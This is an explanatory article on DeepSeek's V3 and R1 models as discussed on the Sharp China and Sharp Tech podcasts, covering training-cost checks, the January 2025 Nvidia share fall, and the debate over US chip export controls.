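# Andrew Sharp and Bill Bishop on DeepSeek and Chinese AI capability

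## The podcasts, their hosts and the DeepSeek models

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write code. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Both came close to the best American models on sale, and V3's reported training cost, $5.576 million, looked tiny. A week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell steeply. Americans began to argue about what the two models meant for their AI companies, export rules and lead over China.

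Andrew Sharp, an American writer and podcaster, discussed DeepSeek and Chinese AI capability on two podcasts during those weeks. He hosts Sharp China with Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, a newsletter about Chinese politics and business, and Sharp Tech with Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology industry. Of the three, Thompson wrote the most detailed arguments about DeepSeek, and Sharp and Bishop are not responsible for them.

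### The hosts and their shows

Sharp came to both subjects from other fields. According to *About Andrew Sharp*, Sharp began in sports journalism, covered basketball for Sports Illustrated, then went to law school and practiced law in Washington for two years before joining Stratechery in 2022 to host podcasts. The biography includes a disclosure relevant to discussions of Nvidia and China: Sharp owns index funds and no individual stocks, but has relatives with money in a critical minerals business and has advised them on geopolitics.

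In *Sharp Tech and Stratechery Plus*, Thompson (2022) announced Sharp Tech that September as a show about how technology works and how it affects the world, with one free episode a week and another, for subscribers, on listeners' questions. Sharp China followed a few months later as a joint venture of Stratechery and Sinocism. Thompson noted that it was the first show in the Stratechery bundle on which he would not regularly appear. Opinions on Sharp China are therefore normally Sharp's or Bishop's.

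Bishop founded Sinocism in 2012. He reads Chinese fluently and summarizes Chinese-language reports for investors, officials and scholars. He had earlier co-founded the financial site MarketWatch, and he lived and worked in China for more than a decade before leaving Beijing in 2015. Thompson wanted the podcast because Sinocism contained too few of Bishop's own opinions. On both shows Sharp is the host and his partner is the specialist, so less of Sharp's own opinion is on record than the show titles suggest.

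### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer trades by algorithm, and firms of that kind often run their own data centers and work obsessively to make them faster. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington research institute, traces much of DeepSeek's skill to that background. High-Flyer also had compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. By mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on the market, and only four other Chinese companies had as many. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 and still runs it.

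The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists V3's size as 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. Full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, though it trailed them on factual questions in English.

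V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its parameters, about 5.5 percent, to process any one token. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token, so V3 needs correspondingly less computation than a dense model of the same size. V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three DeepSeek replaced one large block of the network with 257 small ones, called experts. One of them processes every token. For each of the other 256, the layer computes a score, sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ), where u is the list of numbers that represents the token and eᵢ is a list that the model has learned for expert i. The sigmoid function keeps the score between 0 and 1. The layer sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighting each by its share of the eight scores.

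Each layer's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so if too many tokens go to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that counts only in choosing the top eight. After each training step, the adjustment was lowered by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised by 0.001 for underused ones. DeepSeek also limited each token to four machines, which reduced traffic between machines. This mattered because slow connections are the H800's main weakness.

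R1 starts from the same base model and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers had mostly relied on human judgments for the scores, as Thompson explained in the *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery. For an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced those judgments with two automatic rewards on math, code and logic questions, one for a correct answer and one for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The model produced a group of answers to each question, and the training method adjusted each answer's reward r relative to the group by calculating (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation. Suppose 4 answers in a group of 16 are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer's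 adjusted reward is about +1.7 and each wrong one's about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. With no human-written solutions to imitate, R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math contest.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that this round included a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then collected the best answers, added material on writing and factual questions to make about 800,000 examples, and retrained the base model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered everyday requests. No rule can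 check answers to these, so a second model estimated what people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, credits reinforcement learning for habits such as self-checking and changing strategy midway. DeepSeek rated the finished model level with OpenAI's o1, which Thompson described as the only reasoning model on the market until then.

DeepSeek released both models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. With R1, a company could run inference (using a trained model to answer requests) on its own servers instead of paying OpenAI. Thompson objects to the phrase "open source" because DeepSeek did not release its training data. Sharp and Bishop both use the phrase to mean open weights.

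Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's answers to questions. A company can do this most easily with its own models, but it can also use another company's model through a paid service or even a chat window. DeepSeek partly relied on distillation to make V3, using an early internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3's final training. V3 was in turn used to make R1. DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models, which became one of the disputes of that January.

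### The chip rules

DeepSeek was using H800s because of US export controls. The October 2022 rule barred sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on total processing power and one on the speed of connections to other chips. The A100 and its more powerful successor, the H100, exceeded both, but Nvidia needed to get under only one to sell a chip legally. According to CSIS, it blew tiny fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them as the A800. The H800 is the equivalent version of the H100 and took only minor re-engineering.

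In October 2023 the Biden administration closed that gap by barring the A800 and H800 as well. The H800 had been legal to sell to China for about a year. Nvidia then sold another variant, the H20, which complied with the new limits.

The December 2024 rule instead targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. In January 2025 the administration proposed the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required US permission to sell advanced AI chips to most of the world. Neither rule took the H20 off the Chinese market. At the end of January, *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, described the H20 as the only variant of the H100 still available to Chinese developers.

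### The episodes

The podcast app Metacast lists the episode dates and running times for both shows. The table gives the main episodes from December 2024 to February 2025 on DeepSeek and the chip rules. Sharp China also briefly discussed chip controls on 18 December and 26 February, in episodes that are public only as previews.

| Date | Show | Speakers | Relevant subject | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
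| 4 Dec 2024 | Sharp China | Sharp, Bishop | Last Biden chip controls | Full, 66 min |
| 15 Jan 2025 | Sharp China | Sharp, Bishop | Proposed controls on AI chips | Full, 63 min |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Sharp Tech | Sharp, Thompson | Lessons from R1 | 14 min |
| 27 Jan 2025 | Sharp Tech | Sharp, Thompson | Training costs, Big Tech, chip controls | Preview, 12 min |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Sharp Tech | Sharp, Thompson | Listeners' questions on DeepSeek | Full, 76 min |
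| 30 Jan 2025 | Sharp China | Sharp, Bishop | DeepSeek's origins and its future in China | Preview, 10 min |
| 6 Feb 2025 | Sharp China | Sharp, Bishop | "DeepSeek One Week Later" | Full, 66 min |
| 19 Feb 2025 | Joint episode | Thompson, Bishop | The chip ban | Preview, 16 min |

Sharp and Bishop were questioning the chip rules well before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. The listing for *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* includes an October 2024 episode on the "myriad holes" in the controls. In December, weeks before V3 came out, they discussed why some critics thought the latest update was too weak, and whether Washington was already past its toughest period on China. They discussed the proposed AI chip rules near the end of the mid-January episode, after a long segment on TikTok.

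Sharp Tech first discussed R1 on 23 January, four days before the stock market reacted to it, in an episode mostly about OpenAI and Microsoft. The 27 January episode covered the panic, including the idea that the sudden scrutiny of DeepSeek's costs was a "coping mechanism". Sharp Tech's *The End of DeepSeek Week* (2025) is the one to hear first because it is free, complete and almost entirely about DeepSeek. It compares the company to the Oakland A's, a baseball team famous for winning on a small budget, then discusses distillation, future demand for compute and export controls. Sharp wrote that Thompson "provided answers" on most of these topics and that they ended with unresolved questions about export controls.

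Sharp China's Lunar New Year episode, dated the same day, also discussed distillation, as well as Liang's meeting with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, a subject closer to Bishop's expertise. The February crossover was billed as including "an extended debate on the chip ban", which would cover whether the United States could still change course. The show notes list only Thompson and Bishop as speakers, so none of the views in that episode should be attributed to Sharp.

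The public record is patchy. Where only a preview is free, the show notes list the topics but not the conclusions. Sinocism posts the free Sharp China episodes as audio with a reading list but no transcript, and Metacast's transcripts are available only in its app. The fullest evidence of what Sharp, Thompson and Bishop thought is therefore in their written work. Sharp wrote short notes on DeepSeek for Stratechery's weekly summary at the end of January. Thompson's *DeepSeek FAQ*, dated 27 January, is free and several thousand words long, and he published subscriber updates before and after it. *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks* (Bishop, 2025), an issue of Sinocism from the same day, gives Bishop's first reaction to the crash, the training cost and the export controls in its free opening.

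## The reported training cost and the fall in Nvidia's shares

As Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025, Thompson defended V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million in the *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery. He thought the number was plausible but said it covered only the final training run. He also thought investors were reacting to a short-term shock, and that cheaper AI would help most technology companies in the long run. He admitted that the low cost had been a big surprise to him too.

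That day's podcast episode, Sharp Tech's *72 Hours of DeepSeek Hysteria, What DeepSeek Means for Big Tech* (2025), also covered what models cost to develop. Its show notes do not credit the "coping mechanism" line to either host. The line presumably means that Americans found it easier to doubt the reported cost than to accept that a Chinese company had caught up. That is a fair description of people who doubted the cost of the final run, but less fair to those who asked how much DeepSeek had spent altogether.

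### Checking the $5.576 million

The reported training cost is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, counted the GPU-hours and assumed a price of $2 for each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching V3 to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 each. If the assumed price were $4, the estimate would be about $11 million.

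Outsiders can check the hours, at least roughly. Training requires a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a chip can do only so many per second. If the work would have taken more than 2.664 million GPU-hours even at full speed, DeepSeek's number would be impossible. Thompson supplied the ingredients and left the sum to the reader. V3 needs 333.3 billion operations for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens:

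333.3 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

Thompson put the combined top speed of the 2,048 H800s at 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, training would take about 1.24 million seconds, or 345 hours. For 2,048 chips, that is a minimum of about 0.7 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported using almost four times as many.

Thompson's figure of 333.3 billion operations per token is about nine for each of the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses on a token. The usual rule is six, with two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The research institute Epoch AI used that rule in its own check, *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, and also assumed a slower version of the H800.

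| Assumptions | Operations per token | GPU-hours needed at full speed | Share of the 2.664 million reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's | 333.3 billion | 0.71 million | 27% |
| Six-operation rule, Thompson's chip speed | 222 billion | 0.47 million | 18% |
| Six-operation rule, Epoch AI's chip speed | 222 billion | 0.61 million | 23% |

On any of these assumptions, DeepSeek had plenty of time. Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much, and attributed this to the traffic between chips. Most of the experts that process a token are on other chips. If all the data sent to them had gone over the slower network between machines, one leg would have taken more than 11 days. There are several such legs, so communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by limiting traffic between machines and sending data while the chips were calculating.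 Thompson noted that it also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training cost to estimate that a model of V3's size would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. It estimates a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing.

Some people doubted the reported cost because V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods, which were improving quickly everywhere. SemiAnalysis cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling by a factor of four each year. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so at that rate a model matching it in late December would need less than half the compute,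 and V3's low cost was consistent with that trend.

These checks show that the reported run was possible, and Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, but none of the checks would reveal a failed run that DeepSeek left out of its report. Thompson said the burden of proof was on the doubters, and they have not met it for the final run.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek itself wrote that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which are test runs that change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. These can be expensive. SemiAnalysis reported that multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for shrinking the memory a model needs during a conversation, took a team several months to develop. The figure also excludes:

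- salaries for about 150 staff, with offers to some candidates reportedly above $1.3 million
- collecting and cleaning the training data
- the chips DeepSeek needed to serve its users
- the further training that produced R1.

Nor does it include whatever other companies spent on models that DeepSeek may have distilled.

Thompson wrote that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million." Much of the press coverage missed this. Nusca (2025), in the Fortune newsletter *DeepSeek*, reported that the company's model was "developed in just two months for under $6 million", or 3 to 5 percent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing o1. That percentage compares the cost of the last stage of DeepSeek's project with the cost of OpenAI's entire project.

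Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had made a similar complaint. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he argues that the compute used in a final training run is a good measure of efficiency but a very unhelpful measure of cost. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, he adds that a small number also makes a better story for DeepSeek than "my cluster is bigger than yours."

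The most quoted challenge came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, who said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang had misread a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100.

SemiAnalysis published its own count four days after the crash, based on anonymous industry sources, and it supports Thompson on this point. It estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. CSIS breaks this down into at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and adds 10,000 older A100s. By that breakdown, Wang's figure for H100s is five times too high. Even 10,000 H100s would matter, though, because the chip was never legal to sell to China.

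SemiAnalysis also estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. The final V3 run cost about a third of one percent as much as the servers. SemiAnalysis called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to presenting the price of one part as the cost of the whole product.

But $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. The 2,048 H800s in DeepSeek's report are about a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis counted, so both accounts could be true. The full cost of developing V3 is somewhere between the two figures. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

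The Decoder's headline figure comes from a paper on R1 that DeepSeek published in the journal Nature later in 2025. The original R1 paper had given no training cost. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the figure would show that it had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek eventually reported a cost of only $294,000, using 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on that many chips. DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s on a smaller prototype. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for R1 and said its guess was as likely to be too high as too low.

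The $294,000 figure comes from DeepSeek itself, so it does not completely remove the suspicion. It could also lead to the same mistake as before, because it leaves out the cost of V3, the base model on which R1 was built. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that cost at roughly $6 million. Even the combined figure is well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

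### The fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that Monday, their biggest drop since March 2020. The loss of $589 billion was the largest in stock market history, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Shares in other companies that depended on AI spending fell too. Nusca reports that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19 percent; TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15 percent; and Oracle, which was investing in data centers for OpenAI, fell about 15 percent.

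The timing of the fall is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier and R1 had been out for a week. Sharp wrote in *The World Discovers DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had been a big story in tech "since the holidays" but that Wall Street began to reckon with it only that week. Thompson thought several surprises had come at once: China had caught up with the leading American labs, had done so cheaply, and had done so despite the chip controls.

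Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* suggests that traders sold because someone had tipped them off about tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Donald Trump announced plans for later that day. Shares in Nvidia and TSMC did not fall again after the announcement, as they might have if it had been news to the market. The article admits that it cannot prove this. A simpler explanation for the delay is that DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States by 27 January, so investors who never read technical papers had just heard of the company. DeepSeek remains the more likely cause, though tariffs may have contributed.

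### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Thompson saw reasons to doubt the most optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, "at least in the near term". In his view the company had two main defenses. Developers wrote their programs in CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia was far ahead at linking many chips into what amounts to one large one. American labs had found it easiest to keep buying better Nvidia systems, but DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering on weaker chips was another option. Thompson also thought that cheaper inference might run well on single chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, or on chips designed only for inference.

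On the other side, Thompson argued that DeepSeek's methods might achieve even more on better chips. Sharp Tech's comparison of DeepSeek to the low-budget Oakland A's implies a similar point. The show cast the big American technology companies as the Boston Red Sox, who adopted the A's approach with much more money and won the championship in 2004. SemiAnalysis also expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Thompson's other reasons were that reasoning models get better results by using more compute, and that lower prices should lead people to use AI more.

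That last argument is the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it on the day of the crash, in a post that Thompson thought was aimed at the market. If each answer needs a tenth of the compute, however, total use of compute rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Thompson thought Microsoft might spend less on chips or, "just as likely", see much more use.

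DeepSeek's low prices made its compute savings look larger than they were. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin. A company that cuts its margin still needs the same chips for each answer, so every extra customer adds to demand for chips.

The early signs favored Thompson. SemiAnalysis considered the Jevons paradox overhyped but closer to reality than talk of a glut. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that H100 rental prices had "exploded" after V3 came out and had not slowed after R1. The article also raises the concern that cheaper AI could reduce Nvidia's profit on each chip even as total demand grew.

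Neither a glut nor a collapse in profits had happened by late 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion, assuming no sales of data center computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company expected its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent.

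By then, Thompson had turned to the limited supply of compute. A later Stratechery summary described Nvidia's earnings as still "governed by supply", and in April 2026 Thompson asked how the technology industry would work "in a world of constrained compute".

This is strong evidence against the idea that efficient models would leave the world with too many chips. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because demand might have grown this much anyway. AI companies had been using more compute and becoming more efficient for years before DeepSeek. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that methods were improving threefold a year while computing resources grew 4.6-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed this to labs putting whatever they save into training smarter models. That would increase demand for chips even if lower prices did not lead anyone to use AI more. Nvidia's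 revenue does not show how much of the growth came from either effect, or from Thompson's third factor, the extra compute that reasoning models use.

There is also reason to be cautious about the revenue figures. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia missed the deadline for its full quarterly report, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The company cited a board investigation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and former chief executive, and a material weakness in its internal controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was also examining its accounting.

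Thompson wrote in 2025 that Nvidia was not going away but that its stock faced "a lot more uncertainty". The shares recovered from the DeepSeek fall and reached a record in October 2026. By 20 November they were 46 percent below that record and Nvidia had lost $2.7 trillion in value, according to Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*. Those figures imply that Nvidia was worth about $3.2 trillion, down from roughly $3.5 trillion just before the DeepSeek crash. The plunge on 20 November followed news of the accounting inquiry and came while Nvidia was reporting record sales.

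## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip controls fail

Part of the shock in January 2025 was that DeepSeek had nearly caught up despite the American chip controls. Whether this shows that the controls failed depends on which chips DeepSeek used and when it bought them. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is mainly evidence about an early version of the controls that still allowed those sales.

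### Thompson's position

Thompson did not conclude that the controls had failed. In the FAQ on Stratechery, he wrote that the "easiest argument" was that DeepSeek had made them more important, because America's lead in software was shrinking and no government can embargo software or know-how. Chips are physical objects, and Thompson thought the United States was justified in keeping them from China. He also accepted that DeepSeek would do even better with more compute, so the controls might help in the short term.

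Thompson's doubts were about the controls' side effects. He wrote that earlier versions "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations", because engineers with weaker chips had to make better use of them. Those innovations would also help anyone using smuggled Nvidia chips, or the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. He thought that in the long run the controls would encourage China to build rivals in chips and chipmaking equipment, where the United States was dominant.

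Thompson also worried that Washington would overreact again. In September 2023 Huawei announced a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC had made a similar chip a year earlier, so specialists were not surprised, but officials were, and Thompson blamed their surprise for a dramatic expansion of the controls. After DeepSeek, he said, the United States could expand them again or concentrate on competing, and he clearly preferred competing.

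### What Sharp and Bishop are known to have thought

Much less is on record from the other two. The notes Bishop posted for the December 2024 episode of Sharp China list "takeaways from the past two years of chip controls" as a topic but give no takeaways. The reading list includes a ChinaTalk article arguing that Biden's last round of controls had misfired, but its inclusion doesn't mean either host agreed with it. They also recorded the episode before V3 came out.

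The notes for the Lunar New Year episode do not give Bishop's view of the controls, and the description of the February crossover from Sharp Tech does not indicate which side he or Thompson took. Bishop's newsletter of 27 January touched on the controls, but his fullest public arguments date from August 2025 and February 2026, so they are not evidence of what he thought when DeepSeek's models came out.

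Sharp's view in January 2025 is undocumented. He described the export control questions as unresolved after the 30 January episode, which suggests he still considered the matter open but does not show that he favored either side.

### The gap in the first rule

Nvidia had weakened the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rule, but according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, H800s performed about as well as H100s on the kind of work DeepSeek was doing.

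Nvidia had slowed the links that carry data from one H800 chip to another. Thompson mistakenly described this weakness as limited "memory bandwidth", which is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory.

The October 2023 rule banned sales of the H800 to China, but it did not remove the chips already there. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year later, probably on H800s bought while they were legal. A ban on sales hurts a company only when it needs more chips, or better ones, than it already has. V3 therefore came too early to show whether the tighter rule was working.

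Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. He had an interest in saying so, since it made his engineers' work look more impressive, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls had no effect.

### Did the controls cause the innovations?

Thompson's evidence was the design of V3. He argued that "all of the decisions" behind it made sense only for a company restricted to H800s. He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and optimized much less. His best example was the 20 processing units on each chip that DeepSeek set aside for communication. Nvidia's usual programming system, CUDA, does not allow this, so the engineers had to write instructions in PTX, a lower-level language that is much harder to use.

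DeepSeek's technical report supports part of this, because it describes a design clearly fitted to the company's hardware. The report puts the links between chips in the same machine at 160 gigabytes per second and the network between machines at 50, so the links are 3.2 times as fast. When V3 sends a token to another machine, the token crosses the slower network once, and the links can then pass it to several experts there. In the time the network delivers one token, the links can pass a token to about 3.2 experts. V3 sends each token to at most four machines, so it could use about 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2) without extra delay, and it uses eight.

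But the slowest step in that calculation is sending data over the network between machines. Clusters of H100s also rely on such a network, so limiting each token to four machines would save time on them too. Other parts of the design have little to do with links. Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model is answering questions, and a mixture of experts reduces the amount of arithmetic on any chip. DeepSeek had introduced its versions of both in V2, the previous model. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process than longer ones, and the H100 can do that just as well. Thompson was right about some of DeepSeek's decisions, but not "all" of them.

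The idea that scarcity drove the design has another problem. If SemiAnalysis's count is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on only about a fifth of its H800s, though the others may have been busy with research or serving users.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success did not mean the chip controls had failed, and that the new models made the controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out.

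Amodei first tried to show that V3 was less surprising than it looked. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three or four times less by the end of 2024. He thought V3 was somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, so a cost about eight times lower would be normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. The result is sensitive to that halving, which rested on Amodei's judgment about his own company's product.

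Amodei also rejected Thompson's explanation for the innovations. He guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than they were, and that its engineers were simply very talented. He wrote that every leading lab regularly found ways to save compute, usually with small savings and occasionally with a tenfold one. American labs publish few of their methods, so outsiders cannot easily check either this or Thompson's claim that those labs had neglected efficiency because they could buy better chips.

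Whether the controls made DeepSeek more efficient matters for policy. If they did, they partly undermined their own purpose. If DeepSeek would have found the same methods anyway, the controls only limited how many chip it could use them on. V3's design suggests that both explanations are partly right, though the general savings were probably more important than the techniques for handling slow links between chips.

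Amodei's main argument was about the number of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. The controls, he wrote, were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Otherwise, China would have it too, and could put more of its talent and money into military uses.

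Amodei took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working. The company had H800s from before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that someone must have smuggled. Without the controls, he argued, it would have owned only top-of-the-line H100s. He wanted to ban the H20 as well.

This is a reasonable defense of the controls. But if DeepSeek was not seriously short of chips, the controls had not yet achieved much against one of the companies that mattered most. Amodei's case rested on the effect they would have later, when the leading companies needed far more chips.

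### H20 and H200 sales

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, an AI chip researcher, explained that Nvidia had put the best available memory on the H20 because the October 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. The H20 was poor for training but good for inference, which was becoming more valuable as reasoning models produced longer answers.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion inventory charge as a result. The administration reversed itself after Jensen Huang lobbied Donald Trump directly.

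Bishop thought the reversal was a mistake, according to TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that August. Nvidia argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which Bishop called "fundamentally naive". Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April that China must build its own AI technology, from chips to software. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek might well prefer Nvidia in a normal market, but companies could not put their commercial preferences ahead of the party's. Bishop argued that since China meant to replace Nvidia anyway, H20s would only help its companies keep up in the meantime.

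Thompson's long-run worry makes sense only if China would otherwise have been content to keep buying American chips. The political scientist Milton Mueller puts the same worry more strongly in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, arguing that the controls push Chinese firms toward local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears. Yet he also cites a $47 billion Chinese state fund for the chip industry and official pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia. The fund, launched in 2024, was the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the controls. Bishop therefore has good reason to say that Beijing wanted its own chips regardless. The controls probably changed the behavior of private companies, which now had a commercial reason to put up with Huawei's products.

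Those products were still a poor substitute. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the discussion, Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, were under pressure to use Ascend chips even if it delayed their models, and Huawei engineers were working inside the labs to fix performance problems. Bishop added that a front company had allegedly broken the rules to obtain the silicon for these chips from TSMC. If so, Huawei's progress was partly due to weak enforcement, so it is less useful as evidence that China can manage alone.

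By February 2026 the argument had moved on to the stronger H200. In TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), Bishop said that China could make decent inference chips but not the training chips it needed, and that the H200 would fill this gap. Beijing was prepared to allow some purchases if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. The Commerce Department had approved licenses, but the State Department reportedly had not, so Nvidia had not yet made the sales. IFP, a Washington think tank, also objected that making H200s for China would use scarce memory and manufacturing capacity that could otherwise go to chips for American customers.

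| Chip | Main features | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full computing power and fast links | Barred since its release |
| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Weak for training, fast memory for inference | Stopped in spring 2025, allowed again by August |
| H200 | Stronger than the H100, suitable for training | Awaiting State Department approval in February 2026 |
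| Blackwell | Nvidia's next generation | Barred |

Bishop also mentioned a report that DeepSeek was training its next model on Blackwells, which it was not supposed to have. Chinese companies could also rent as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted in overseas data centers. "It is not a clean set of controls by any means," he told TBPN. This is consistent with what he had said in August, because a Chinese company that has to smuggle its chips or rent them abroad is still worse off than one that can order them from Nvidia. China's interest in H200s also suggests that the controls were having some effect on training.

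### The events of November 2026

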